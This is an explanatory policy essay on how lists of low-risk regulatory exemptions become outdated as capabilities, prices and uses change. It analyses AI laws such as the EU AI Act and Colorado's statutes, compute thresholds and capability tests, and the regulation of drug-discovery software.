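# How lists of low-risk exemptions go out of date when capabilities change

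## What a low-risk exemption is and how it goes out of date

Laws that control a technology usually leave part of it alone. The European Union's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, is a recent example. Its drafters banned a few practices, put heavy duties on systems for sensitive uses such as hiring or predicting crime, and left most other systems free of new requirements. The European Commission's first draft, published in April 2021, contained no duties for general-purpose models, which can write a letter, a computer program or a legal argument on request. Smuha (2025) recounts in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* that these models spread quickly after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and that the legislators added obligations for the companies behind them before signing the final text in June 2024. The legislators were lucky that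 the negotiations took three years, because this let them close the gap before the Act became law.

A law's exemption list is the set of uses, products or performance levels that it leaves free of its duties or puts under much lighter ones. Some drafters write out the exemptions, while others write a control list, which names what officials regulate and leaves the rest free. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement, uses control lists. According to the WTO, its 42 participating states agree on which weapons and dual-use goods to list, and each state then applies its own export controls to them. Dual-use goods have ordinary purposes but are also useful for weapons, attacks or other serious harm. For example, a machine tool may be able to shape both car parts and missile parts. The current lists, on the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page, include changes that the states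 agreed at their 2025 plenary.

Anything that no control list names falls into a residual category. US export rules give this category a code, EAR99. People call the AI Act's version "minimal risk", a name taken from the pyramid diagram the Commission uses to explain the Act. Gil Gasiola, in *Rebuilding the pyramid* (2025), points out that the Act itself neither mentions this level nor gives criteria for it. A system belongs there because it fits no other category. A residual category is in effect an exemption list that nobody wrote, so nobody recorded why each item in it was safe.

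The Act defines an AI system so broadly that imposing duties on everything covered would burden a great many harmless programs, and Gil Gasiola sees the tiers as the device that keeps the law proportionate. Replacing the lists with a general goal would make the law last longer but give people less guidance. The Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses illustrates this with car brakes in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007). A rule that all cars must have anti-lock brakes goes out of date as soon as someone invents a different brake that works as well. A rule about stopping distances lasts longer, until someone builds a car that bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. A rule that everyone must act to preserve human life would never go out of date, but it would give a car manufacturer almost no guidance. Rules that people can follow have to be more specific, which makes them depend on facts that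 can change.

### Three assumptions

A judgement that something is low-risk rests on three assumptions, whether or not the drafters spelled them out. The first is about what the item can do. The second is about which hazards matter, meaning the kinds of harm the drafters judged the exemption against, such as injury to patients or help to weapon makers. The third is about who can get the item and use it, which depends on its price, the skill it takes and who sells it. The exemption goes out of date when any one of these assumptions becomes false.

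In an imaginary exemption for small hobby drones, the drafters assume that the drones can lift nothing heavier than a camera. A stronger motor would make that false. The drafters have collisions with aircraft in mind and haven't considered smuggling into prisons. They also expect the buyers to be weekend enthusiasts, but a price of twenty dollars would change who buys the drones.

Bennett Moses points out that people write rules with "explicit and implicit assumptions as to what is possible". Traffic law, for example, limits how fast cars may go but not how high they may fly. Kaminski (2022), in *Technological “Disruption” of the Law’s Imagined Scene*, borrows the phrase "imagined regulatory scene" for the setting policymakers have in mind when they argue about a rule, and adds that it is the social use of a technology that alters the scene. This matters for exemptions because a device can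 stay the same for years while the people using it change completely.

In *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement*, Evans (2009) argues that international cooperation on export controls rests on a similar set of three assumptions: that states can know whom to target, can control the transfer of technology, and can define the controlled items. The first corresponds to deciding who is harmless, and the third usually involves a claim about what an item does. Evans lists no separate assumption about hazards, perhaps because states mostly agree on what they fear in arms control. We cannot assume the same agreement in software or biology.

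### How a sound exemption becomes a false one

There are at least five routes.

- The item gains abilities. Games consoles were toys, until their processors grew fast enough to meet the limits in export rules.
- A complementary tool removes a bottleneck. In 1992 the US Congress arranged for copyright owners to receive compensation for digital copying, which at the time meant copying onto digital tape; it left other digital copying outside the scheme, and the internet then turned that remainder into most of the copying there was.
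- The price falls. Some US states let cattle owners off paying for the damage their animals did unless the farmer had put up a lawful fence, which kept the range open only as long as fencing was expensive, and barbed wire made it cheap.
- A hazard nobody had considered appears. Researchers took a drug-design model that steered away from toxic molecules and inverted it, so that it proposed poisons.
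- A general system absorbs the specialised category. An exemption for translation software, say, loses its meaning once the translator is a general-purpose model that also does a thousand other things.

For three of these routes (the complementary tool, the falling price and the unconsidered hazard), an inspector who examined the exempt item would find nothing new. Barbed wire, for example, did not change the cattle themselves. A regulator who checks exempt products against their specifications will therefore catch the console but miss changes that come by these three routes.

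Friedman (2001), in *Does Technology Require New Law?*, sorts the effects of technology on law similarly. Technology can change how difficult or expensive it is to break or enforce a rule, the facts that justify the rule, or facts that lawmakers took for granted. In the third case, the legal categories themselves become "obsolete, even meaningless". The translation example is one such case. A regulator could still list "translation software", but the term would no longer refer to a kind of product with a known level of danger.

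### Three things that resemble ageing

An exemption can be wrong from the start, or it can go out of date. Bennett Moses argues that a lawmaker who enacts a badly aimed rule has made a mistake, whereas after technology changes, critics can accuse the lawmaker of slowness but not necessarily of an initial error. She supports this distinction with two ideas, both called "open texture". For the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, a word like "vehicle" has a clear core (a working car) and a doubtful fringe (a bicycle, roller skates), and a careful drafter can shrink the fringe with a definition. For the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, no definition can rule out every doubtful case, because the world can produce something that no one thought to exclude, such as a finch that spontaneously explodes. Exemptions that go out of date have the problem Waismann described.

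Railway injury law is a hard case because it is unclear whether its exemption went out of date or was partly wrong from the start. Nineteenth-century judges limited employers' liability for injuries to their workers. In an early English case, *Priestley v. Fowler*, the court reasoned that a servant was at least as well placed as his master to see that a van was overloaded, so making the master liable would only encourage carelessness. A Massachusetts court applied this reasoning to railroads in 1842. Air brakes and automatic couplers later made the companies the party best able to prevent deaths, since only they could install the equipment. They had little reason to do so. Of 94,787 new freight cars in the United States in 1890, only 16,287 had train brakes and about a third had automatic couplers. In 1893 Congress required the equipment and took the defence away from companies that did without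 it. The exemption seems to have gone out of date if the judges were right about railroads in 1842, but Bennett Moses writes only "even if" they were right, and there is room for doubt. The injured man in that case was an engine driver, hurt because another employee had mishandled a switch, and it is hard to see what he could have done about it. The exemption may already have been partly wrong, with the new brakes only making the error harder to defend.

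Hazards the drafters didn't consider raise the same difficulty, since the danger may have existed unnoticed when they wrote the list. A workable test is to check what experts were saying at the time. The drafters made an error if they ignored an available warning, but the exemption aged if it took a new method or experiment to reveal the danger. This distinction matters in practice because a duty to review the list after some event can catch exemptions that have aged, while an original error may stay on the list for decades without any event to expose it.

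Relabelling is a different problem, because the list itself can be sound and the remedy is enforcement. Tax lawyers do something similar when they use a loophole to rearrange a client's affairs so that a tax rule no longer applies. Bennett Moses distinguishes such schemes from railways or genetic testing because people design the schemes to defeat the rule.

Ageing and relabelling are hard to tell apart when a product changes but its description does not. Under the AI Act, a provider whose system falls in one of the sensitive areas can avoid the high-risk duties by judging that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only "a narrow procedural task". Suppose a tool sorts job applications by date, then an update lets it rank the applicants, and the provider leaves the old assessment on file. Ageing often begins this way, with a product gaining an ability. But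 the Act's text is as sound as it was before, and once the provider understands what the update did, it is choosing to keep the old description, which it seems right to call relabelling by omission.

Legislators may also exempt a category without being mistaken about its dangers, perhaps because they think the hazard is real but worth accepting for the sake of trade or liberty. Radio shows that it can be hard to tell such a choice from a judgment about the hazard. When Congress passed the Radio Act of 1927, the only technical way to prevent interference was to keep transmitters on separate frequencies, which justified exclusive rights. Techniques dating from the 1940s let several transmitters share a frequency, and US regulators have since opened more of the spectrum to common use. Bennett Moses thinks it difficult to deny that the main rationale for exclusive rights has weakened, but she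 allows that private ownership might still be the best arrangement. Opening the spectrum was therefore a response to technical change and also expressed a view about property. Evans finds a similar, ongoing contest in export control, between officials who treat dual-use technology as a security problem and a rival framing in which the problem is how to market it. A company that asks for a chip to be released from controls because foreign rivals already sell an equivalent is making a factual claim and also pursuing a sale. A decision to exempt something was political if it would stand even if the evidence about the hazard turned out to be false.

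### Ageing in both directions

A list goes out of date when it still exempts something that has become dangerous or still restricts something that has become ordinary. Bennett Moses illustrates both problems with a rule that bans vehicles from a park to keep it quiet and its air clean. The rule would needlessly keep out a newly invented bubble car that is silent, emits nothing and bounces off people harmlessly. It might not cover a new hover car that is noisy and dirty but flies above the park instead of driving through it.

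An exemption can also shrink without anyone amending it. Courts generally refuse written statements whose author does not appear as a witness. They made an exception for business records if, among other conditions, the entry was the original or the first permanent copy. Computers constantly overwrite their records, so once firms kept their accounts on computers, even routine ledgers failed this condition. Bennett Moses remarks that a rule can cover too much just because its exception covers too little. Many courts changed the rule to admit print-outs.

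People notice an unnecessary licence requirement sooner than an outdated exemption. A firm that needs a licence to sell an ordinary product knows about the requirement and can lobby against it. When an exempt product becomes dangerous, nobody complains until it hurts someone, and regulators are mostly looking elsewhere. Black and Baldwin (2012), in *When Risk-Based Regulation Aims Low*, observe that regulators tend to concentrate, at least at first, on high risks, although low-risk firms and activities usually make up most of what they oversee. An interview in The Regulatory Review's *Risk-Based Regulatory Regimes* adds that low risks can together have a fairly high impact over time. Regulators therefore have reason to monitor exempt products as a group, even when each one deserves its exemption.

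Under the AI Act, a provider in a sensitive area can argue its system out of the high-risk tier by assessing the concrete case. Gil Gasiola finds no equivalent procedure for moving a system up from the minimal-risk category when the concrete case shows a significant danger but the system matches none of the listed criteria. He calls this "a significant loophole". He may overstate it a little, since Smuha notes that the annexes listing high-risk systems, unlike the list of prohibited practices, can be updated. An update can therefore move a whole kind of use into the high-risk tier, but there is still no procedure for reclassifying a single dangerous system in an unlisted use.

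### The pacing problem

Legal scholars have studied the wider question of how law fails to keep up with technology for several decades. Bennett Moses identifies four kinds of problem. Lawmakers may need a new rule for a new activity. They may be unsure how an old rule applies: after in vitro fertilisation, "mother" could mean the woman who supplied the egg or the woman who gave birth. An old rule may cover things it shouldn't or omit things it should cover. Or it may be obsolete, because people no longer do what it regulates, its justification no longer holds, or enforcement has become too expensive. An out-of-date exemption is typically of the third kind, because the rule still omits something after the reason for omitting it has gone.

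In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, defines the pacing problem as the situation where "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". He blames lawmakers for writing as if technology and society stood still, and legislatures, agencies and courts for becoming slower. One of his examples of the first fault concerns air pollution. In 1990 the US Congress set increasingly strict requirements for areas with too much ozone and tied them to the limit then in force, 0.12 parts per million averaged over an hour. Congress treated that limit as permanent, even though the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review it every five years. When the agency replaced the limit in 1997, the requirements no longer made sense, although no invention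 was involved, and years of litigation followed.

In the introduction to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), Andrew Askland writes that regulations often address "a snapshot of a technology" that is already moving away from the concepts in them. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) connects this pacing problem with a dilemma named after David Collingridge. Officials can easily change a technology's course while it is young, but by the time they know its effects, it has become entrenched and is hard to change. Officials often grant exemptions early in this process, betting that the risk is low before they know the technology's effects.

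### Whether "law lags technology" is too vague

Bennett Moses was among those who raised a good objection to saying that law can't keep up with technology. *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* (Bennett Moses 2003) complains that people who say this usually give no "meaningful definition" of keeping up. Most inventions need no legal response. Murder is still murder when the weapon is a newly designed device. *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?* (Bennett Moses 2007) gives more examples. Traffic rules apply to cars with electric windows, and a Massachusetts court had little trouble accepting a typed name at the end of an email as a signature, because earlier courts had accepted typed names on telegrams. Describing law and technology as being in a race also wrongly implies that each has a measurable position, and saying only that the law is behind doesn't tell a reformer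 which rule to change.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further and reverses the complaint, arguing that new technology provokes wonder, then fear, then hurried legislation. It says the resulting statutes protect established firms and turn out brittle, when the general tools of the common law could have handled most of the trouble. The argument has some force for exemptions, because the maker of a product exempt from a control regime can still be sued or prosecuted. That is reassuring when the harm is modest and the victim can find the maker and sue, but much less so when the danger is that the product will help a weapon maker in another country.

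Bennett Moses answers the charge of vagueness with a checklist. The first step is to list the new things, activities and relationships that a technology makes possible, and the old ones it displaces. The second is to decide which of them need restricting. The third is to go through the existing rules and their purposes, and ask whether each rule has worked partly because some new thing did not exist or some old thing did. The last is to ask whether the rule applies to the new things and whether, given its purpose, it should. She admits that doing this rigorously might take a professional lifetime, and that people who disagree about a statute's purpose will reach different answers.

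The task is far smaller for a single exemption, and the reply seems to succeed there. An official can't act on a complaint that the law is behind on drones, but can act on one that says a particular exemption was safe because the drones could not carry a kilogram, and now they can. The second complaint identifies the entry, the assumption behind it and the fact that has changed, and anyone with a drone and a scale can check it. The method requires a recorded reason for the exemption, which a residual category lacks.

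## Exempting by named use, by intended purpose, by compute or by tested ability

Drafters of an AI exemption have to choose a property of a system that officials can check. They have mostly used four: the product's name, the purpose its provider declares, the amount of computing used to train it, and its scores on tests. Each is only a proxy for danger, so the exemption goes out of date when the danger grows and the property stays the same. This happens much more easily with some of these properties than with others.

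### Colorado's list of harmless technologies

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), the first comprehensive AI law in a US state, contained the plainest list of names. The law was about discrimination. It classed a system as high-risk if, once deployed, it made a "consequential decision" or was a substantial factor in making one. Such a decision affects whether, or on what terms, someone gets education, work, credit, housing, insurance, health care, legal help or an essential government service. Businesses using a high-risk system would have had to assess its impact every year, tell consumers about it and let them appeal against adverse decisions.

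The legislators then named eighteen technologies that were not high-risk:

- "artificial intelligence-enabled video games"
- security tools, namely "cybersecurity", "firewall", "anti-virus", "anti-malware", spam and robocall filters, and anti-fraud technology that does not use facial recognition
- office tools, namely "spreadsheets", "calculators", "spell-checking", "databases" and "data storage"
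- the machinery of the internet, namely "networking", "web caching", domain registration, website loading, and "web hosting or any similar technology"
- technology that converses with consumers to inform them, refer them, make recommendations or answer questions, if its use policy forbids discriminatory or harmful content

Every technology on the list is exempt unless, when deployed, it makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in one. A substantial factor is output from an AI system that helps make the decision and could change the outcome.

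This condition repeats the definition of a high-risk system, so the list has no legal effect. A video game that decides nothing about anyone's job would not be high-risk even without the list. If an employer screens applicants with a puzzle game, the game loses its exemption. Naming these products presumably reassured the companies that make them. The same subsection also exempts systems intended for "a narrow procedural task", and that exemption did have an effect because it lacks the condition.

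A list with this condition can hardly go out of date where the hazard is discrimination, because the exemption also depends on what the system actually does. The condition doesn't keep the list current for other hazards. "Cybersecurity" was a sensible entry in a law about job applicants and borrowers, since a program that looks for flaws in software is rarely used to decide who gets a mortgage. Colorado's legislators never judged whether such programs pose a low risk of cyberattacks, so their list doesn't justify the same exemption in a law about cyberattacks.

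Later drafts suggest that lawmakers were already uneasy with the bare names. The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning consumer protections in interactions with artificial intelligence systems*, a bill to amend the Act, left video games off its list when it was introduced. It exempted databases and spreadsheets only if they "do no more than organize data" that the user already has, and it replaced the word "cybersecurity" with a description that included intrusion and malware detection. These entries describe functions, so it is easier to notice when a product does more than they cover.

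The 2024 list never took effect. The Act was due to start on 1 February 2026, but legislators moved the date to 30 June after businesses complained about its complexity, according to an update to BABL AI's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024). The AI company xAI then sued, and the state's attorney general agreed to hold off enforcement. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The complaints were about the burden of the Act's duties, and the repeal was not a response to exemptions that had become dangerous.

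The new law covers automated technology that materially influences a consequential decision, and it still excludes antivirus software, firewalls, databases, calculators and spell-checkers by name. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, it also excludes spreadsheets, but now only those without machine learning, a condition that was absent in 2024. Two years later, the drafters evidently thought the word "spreadsheet" covered two kinds of product, one of which could rank people.

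The 2026 drafters also excluded certain uses in cybersecurity, fraud prevention and identity verification from the definition of a consequential decision. This exemption is stronger than the 2024 one, under which a fraud filter would have become high-risk if it caused a lender to refuse somebody a loan. If the new exclusion covers the filter, no later condition can make it high-risk, so the exclusion is sound only while these uses stay as harmless to consumers as the drafters supposed.

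### A fast track for familiar products

The Center for AI Policy, a research organisation in Washington, used names for a different purpose in a model bill for the US Congress, which it announced in April 2024 in *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The bill would have created a federal agency to license the most powerful systems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through it section by section in *RTFB* and described four tiers.

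- A low-concern system used less than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic steps of computer arithmetic) in its final training run, and its developer had no duties.
- A medium-concern system used at least that much. Its developer had to register the training plan, test the system every month, and stop training and report if it scored 80% on any of certain benchmarks.
- A high-concern system had at least one capability that could pose a major security risk, or was near the frontier of AI development. It needed separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and deployment.
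- An extremely high-concern system needed further safeguards.

The bill named specific uses at the permit stage, where some applicants could file a "fast-track" form of less than two pages. Its examples were self-driving cars, navigation, recommendation engines, fraud detection, weather forecasting, tools for finding minerals, economic forecasting, search engines and image generators. Unlike Colorado's list, this one would have had a real effect, because a familiar product could qualify for the short form at a level where others faced a full review.

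Mowshowitz thought that the list started well and became less convincing towards the end, with image generators the most doubtful entry. He argued that the fast track should depend mainly on a system's underlying capabilities and much less on its use. A specialised purpose doesn't establish that the system is safe to train, or that people will use it only as the applicant expects. He allowed that the drafters may have had small jobs in mind, such as a company giving an existing model some extra training so that it can recommend films. A short form makes sense for such a job because the company adds little to the existing model, not because the model is used for recommendations.

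He also criticised the bill's yearly review. By 1 September each year, the head of the agency had to check whether the thresholds for high concern were adequate and fix any that weren't. Mowshowitz wanted the check to cover whether each threshold was still necessary as well as whether it was strict enough. He is right, because an agency that has to check only for adequacy can tighten limits on its own initiative but has no occasion to loosen them, so needless restrictions would pile up until somebody lobbied against them. The review also covered only the thresholds, at least as he describes it, so the fast-track names had no yearly check.

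The Center for AI Policy published a new version of its model legislation in April 2025. *Model Legislation* (2025) summarises it as a system of permits based on independent private audits, with hardware monitoring, liability reform and emergency powers. The summary does not mention a fast track. If auditors examine each system before it gets a permit, the law has less need for a list of named exemptions, though a short form for weather models could still save time.

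### The provider's stated purpose in the EU

The EU's legislators relied more on what a provider says its system is for. Their AI Act bans some uses, sets a high-risk tier, and imposes transparency duties on certain uses, such as generating synthetic images. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside check under EU safety law. It can also be high-risk because its intended purpose falls in one of eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

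A system in one of the eight areas can still be exempt from the tier under Article 6(3) if it meets any one of four conditions, which the law firm Barnes & Thornburg set out in *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines* (2026). The system must perform a narrow procedural task; improve the result of something a person has already done; detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from those patterns, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it; or do preparatory work for an assessment. Two of these conditions also appear in Colorado's 2024 Act, in almost the same words.

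None of these exemptions covers a system that profiles people, which means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person. A tool that predicts which applicants will perform well is high-risk even if its provider calls the work preparatory. Because this override depends on what the system does, an update that adds profiling ends the exemption at once, without any amendment to the law.

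The rest of Article 6(3) depends on the provider's account, which a provider can write to fit the exemption. The Commission tried to limit this in draft guidelines that it opened for comment until 23 June 2026. According to Barnes & Thornburg, the draft makes providers responsible for describing a clear and unambiguous purpose, and a provider can't escape the high-risk tier merely by saying it excludes high-risk uses. The Act also places a provider's duties on anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. These rules deal reasonably well with a business that openly turns a scheduling program into a hiring program. They work less well when thousands of customers gradually start using a general assistant to compare job candidates, because no single firm has announced a new purpose.

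Officials can discover such drift only if they know which systems are relying on the exemption. The European Union's original *Artificial intelligence act* (2024) therefore required providers that judged their systems not to be high-risk under Article 6(3) to register them in an EU database before selling them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but kept this duty. In its preamble, the regulation calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" but says that the requirements should be simpler. Providers must still document their assessment before their systems go on the market, and national authorities should be able to request it.

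The same regulation, commonly called the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), simplifies the registration form by removing the list of member states where the system is on sale and the short summary of the grounds for judging that it is not high-risk. The summary was the most useful line on the form, because the soundness of such an exemption depends on particular facts. A provider still enters the system's purpose and the condition it relies on, so an outsider can learn that a firm claims to perform a narrow procedural task, but not why the firm thinks so. The reasons stay in the provider's own file, which an official will read only after deciding to ask for it.

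The same amendments include a better-designed exemption for product safety. Systems that serve only purposes such as convenience, user assistance or performance optimisation no longer count as safety components, but any system whose failure would endanger health and safety does count, whatever its purpose. The new ban on "nudification" systems also doesn't rely on purpose alone. The amendments are more generous to older high-risk systems. The duties for the eight areas start on 2 December 2027, and a system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A change in who uses a system, or in how many people use it, would not end the exemption.

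### Limits on training compute

A compute threshold avoids arguments about names and purposes by using a number. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Its provider must then evaluate the model, reduce any risks on the scale of the whole EU market, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, in addition to producing the documentation required of all general-purpose model providers. A provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, which places its provider under the same duties.

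Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue for compute limits in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Developers can estimate compute before they start training, and outsiders can check the figure afterwards. Compute also rises with capability and cost, so a high threshold mostly affects firms that can afford lawyers and safety teams. They recommend compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, but do not think it alone should determine which safeguards a developer needs.

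Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain and too changeable for a fixed threshold. Small models repeatedly outperform much larger, earlier ones. Developers also improve models in ways that add little to training compute, for example by letting a model compute for longer before it answers.

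Both sides treat compute as a rough proxy, but they differ on how much it matters when a compute threshold misses something. A few misses are tolerable if the threshold only decides which models a regulator examines first. Misses matter more if it grants an exemption, because nobody has to examine a model below the threshold.

A short calculation shows how quickly the misses can accumulate. Suppose an ability takes C FLOP to produce today, and better methods divide that requirement by r every year. After t years it is C/r^t, and it drops below a limit L when

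t = log(C/L) / log(r).

Suppose an ability needs 10^25 FLOP, the limit is 10^24, and the compute required falls by a factor of r = 3 each year, which is roughly the historical pace for language models up to 2023. The requirement then reaches the limit after t = log(10)/log(3), or about 2.1 years. This would take 3.3 years if the requirement halved each year, and one year if it fell tenfold each year.

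At this rate, a developer who needed 10^25 FLOP for some ability in April 2024, when the Center for AI Policy published its bill, could have produced the same ability below the bill's 10^24 line by about May 2026. The first model would have faced monthly tests and the second none. Even with yearly reviews, the compute needed for a given ability could fall to a third between one review and the next.

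A regulator could keep the exempt level of ability constant by dividing the limit by three each year, from 10^24 to about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two. But each cut brings developers with smaller budgets under the rules, and sparing them was one of the main reasons to use a compute limit. The regulator could instead leave the limit unchanged and accept that the exemption covers more capable models every year. The choice depends on whether the ability in question was dangerous or only impressive when the drafters set the limit.

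### Why a faster fall in loss does not give a new rate

The threefold rate is a historical estimate and may well be too low now. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) released OpenAI's internal measurements of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, plotted the figures for 13 OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

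It would be a mistake to put seven into the formula in place of three. The formula needs the yearly fall in compute for a fixed result, and the chart shows results without the compute behind them. Researchers often describe the relation with an equation of the form

loss = E + A / (e × C)^a,

where C is compute, e is the efficiency of the training methods, and E, A and a are constants. Doubling the compute lowers the loss exactly as much as doubling the efficiency. Only growth in e lets a given ability slip under a compute threshold. If the company simply spent more, its new models would have more compute behind them and the threshold would work as the drafters intended.

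A LessWrong user, gw (2026), offers roughly that explanation in *gw's Shortform*. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and expanded its training runs in quick succession. gw doesn't claim to know whether this happened, but considers it the leading hypothesis. But a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that gains in compute efficiency appear to be a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. Both could be true, because the accumulated research in gw's account would itself have raised efficiency. We can't tell from the published losses how much of the fall came from research and how much from spending.

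OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, so the figures may not carry over to biology or persuasion. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. This is a large omission, because two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

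Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is better evidence on ability itself. The research group compared four capability measures and found strong signs of acceleration in three, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. So the threefold rate is probably now too low for abilities like mathematics and coding, but these results don't provide a replacement.

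Pachocki would like developers to use loss as a shared basis for safety standards. Loss falls when training methods improve, so a limit on loss accounts for gains that a limit on compute does not. But the comparison of GPT-4o and o3 shows how an exemption based on loss would fail, since one cut-off would have treated the two models alike. Such an exemption would also give developers a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, one of the problems that Lorica reports from Anthropic's discussion of limits based on loss.

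### Testing what a system can do

The most direct approach is to test for the ability that worried the drafters. A test score does not depend on a product's name or its provider's intentions, and it can reflect gains from better training methods that a compute limit would miss. Testing also works when a general model can do the job of a specialised product, because an examiner can test the model for dangerous chemistry even if its provider sells it as a translator. Monthly tests of the kind in the Center for AI Policy's bill would detect a gain in ability within weeks, while a legislature might take years.

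Measuring ability is the main difficulty. A high score shows that a system has an ability, but a low one may only mean that the examiner prompted it badly or didn't give it the tools a determined user would. A developer that wants to stay exempt has little reason to look harder. Lorica also notes that many benchmarks have become obsolete, and once ordinary models all score above 80%, a rule like the one in the 2024 bill would put them all in the high-concern tier. Replacing the benchmarks solves this, but each new test changes the exemption list, and someone has to decide whether 80% on the new test means the same as 80% on the old one.

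Tests also detect only the dangers their designers thought of. A model that passes every test on biology and hacking may have another harmful use that nobody has studied. Test scores also don't reflect changes in price or access, such as a 90% price cut or a hundredfold increase in the number of people who can use the system.

Compute thresholds also give companies more legal certainty than ability tests. A company can work out its training compute in advance and know which rules will apply, but it can't be sure of a test score until the model exists. Mowshowitz found it odd that developers had to supply final benchmark scores when registering a training plan, before any training. Under the 80% rule, a company could spend most of its budget and then have to stop in the middle of a run. He had a similar worry about the permits, since the agency would score applications against loosely specified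 criteria and a company could assemble expensive resources without knowing what would get it approved. He wanted clearer rules, but he also thought companies could too easily game any purely technical set of requirements. More room for judgement would make the tests harder to game, but companies would be less able to predict the outcome.

The bill's drafters reduced the cost by combining methods. A compute limit of 10^24 FLOP determined which developers had to test their models, and the scores then helped determine who needed a permit. This spares small developers the expense of testing and is close to the role Heim and Koessler recommend for compute. It also keeps the weakness of compute limits, because a model trained efficiently enough to stay under the limit would never be given the tests that might have shown it to be dangerous.

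| The exemption depends on | Examples | How it goes out of date | What it takes to keep it current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named use | Colorado's 2024 list; the fast-track list in the Center for AI Policy's bill | A product gains abilities under the same name, or someone applies the list to a hazard it was not written for | Rewriting entries, preferably as descriptions of functions |
| Intended purpose | Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act | The system or its users change while the stated purpose stays the same | Comparing providers' files with actual use |
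| Training compute | The EU's 10^25 FLOP presumption; the bill's 10^24 FLOP line | The same ability needs less compute each year | Lowering the number, which brings in smaller developers |
| Tested ability | The bill's monthly tests with an 80% limit | Benchmarks become too easy or miss new hazards | Repeated testing and new benchmarks, with less certainty for developers |

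## Drug discovery: harmless to patients, useful for weapons

In drug discovery, chemists look for a molecule that might become a medicine, usually years before any patient takes it. A company may use software to propose thousands of molecules, make a few dozen of them, and drop nearly all of those after tests in cells and animals. Medicines regulators have reasonably been lenient about AI at this stage, because if the software proposes a bad molecule, the company wastes money and later tests should catch the problem. But the same software can help someone look for poisons, and the tests that protect patients don't prevent that use.

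### Why regulators left discovery alone

The European Medicines Agency assesses medicines for the European Union. In the draft of its *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2023), the agency wrote that drug discovery may be "a low risk setting from a regulatory perspective", because poor performance "often mainly affects the sponsor", meaning the company that pays for the research. People still repeat this wording, but the agency changed it in the final paper (2024), writing that AI in discovery "can be low regulatory impact if non-optimal performance only affects the developer".

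The agency had stopped using "high risk" as a general label because, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs professionals, the AI Act had by then given the phrase a specific legal meaning. The final paper uses "high patient risk" for systems that affect patient safety and "high regulatory impact" for systems that substantially affect the agency's decisions. This made the exemption more precise, replacing the draft's generalisation about what happens in discovery with a condition that a company can check. In both versions, the stricter principles for laboratory and animal studies apply once results from discovery become part of the evidence for approving a drug.

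This exemption is well made for the hazard it addresses, because it specifies who a failure would hurt and stops applying when a failure could hurt someone else. But someone who uses a discovery model to find a poison creates neither patient risk nor regulatory impact, as the agency defines them. Beyond patient safety, the agency asked companies to check their models and data for ethical problems and for bias against people with less common genes, but it did not mention deliberate misuse.

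In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced draft guidance on AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The notice, FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), states that the guidance "does not address the use of AI models" in drug discovery. The trade publication pharmaphorum, in *Regulating the invisible hand*, explains that discovery comes well before the decisions the agency has to make. The FDA left discovery out because it had no decision to make at that stage, so the omission is not a finding that discovery is low-risk.

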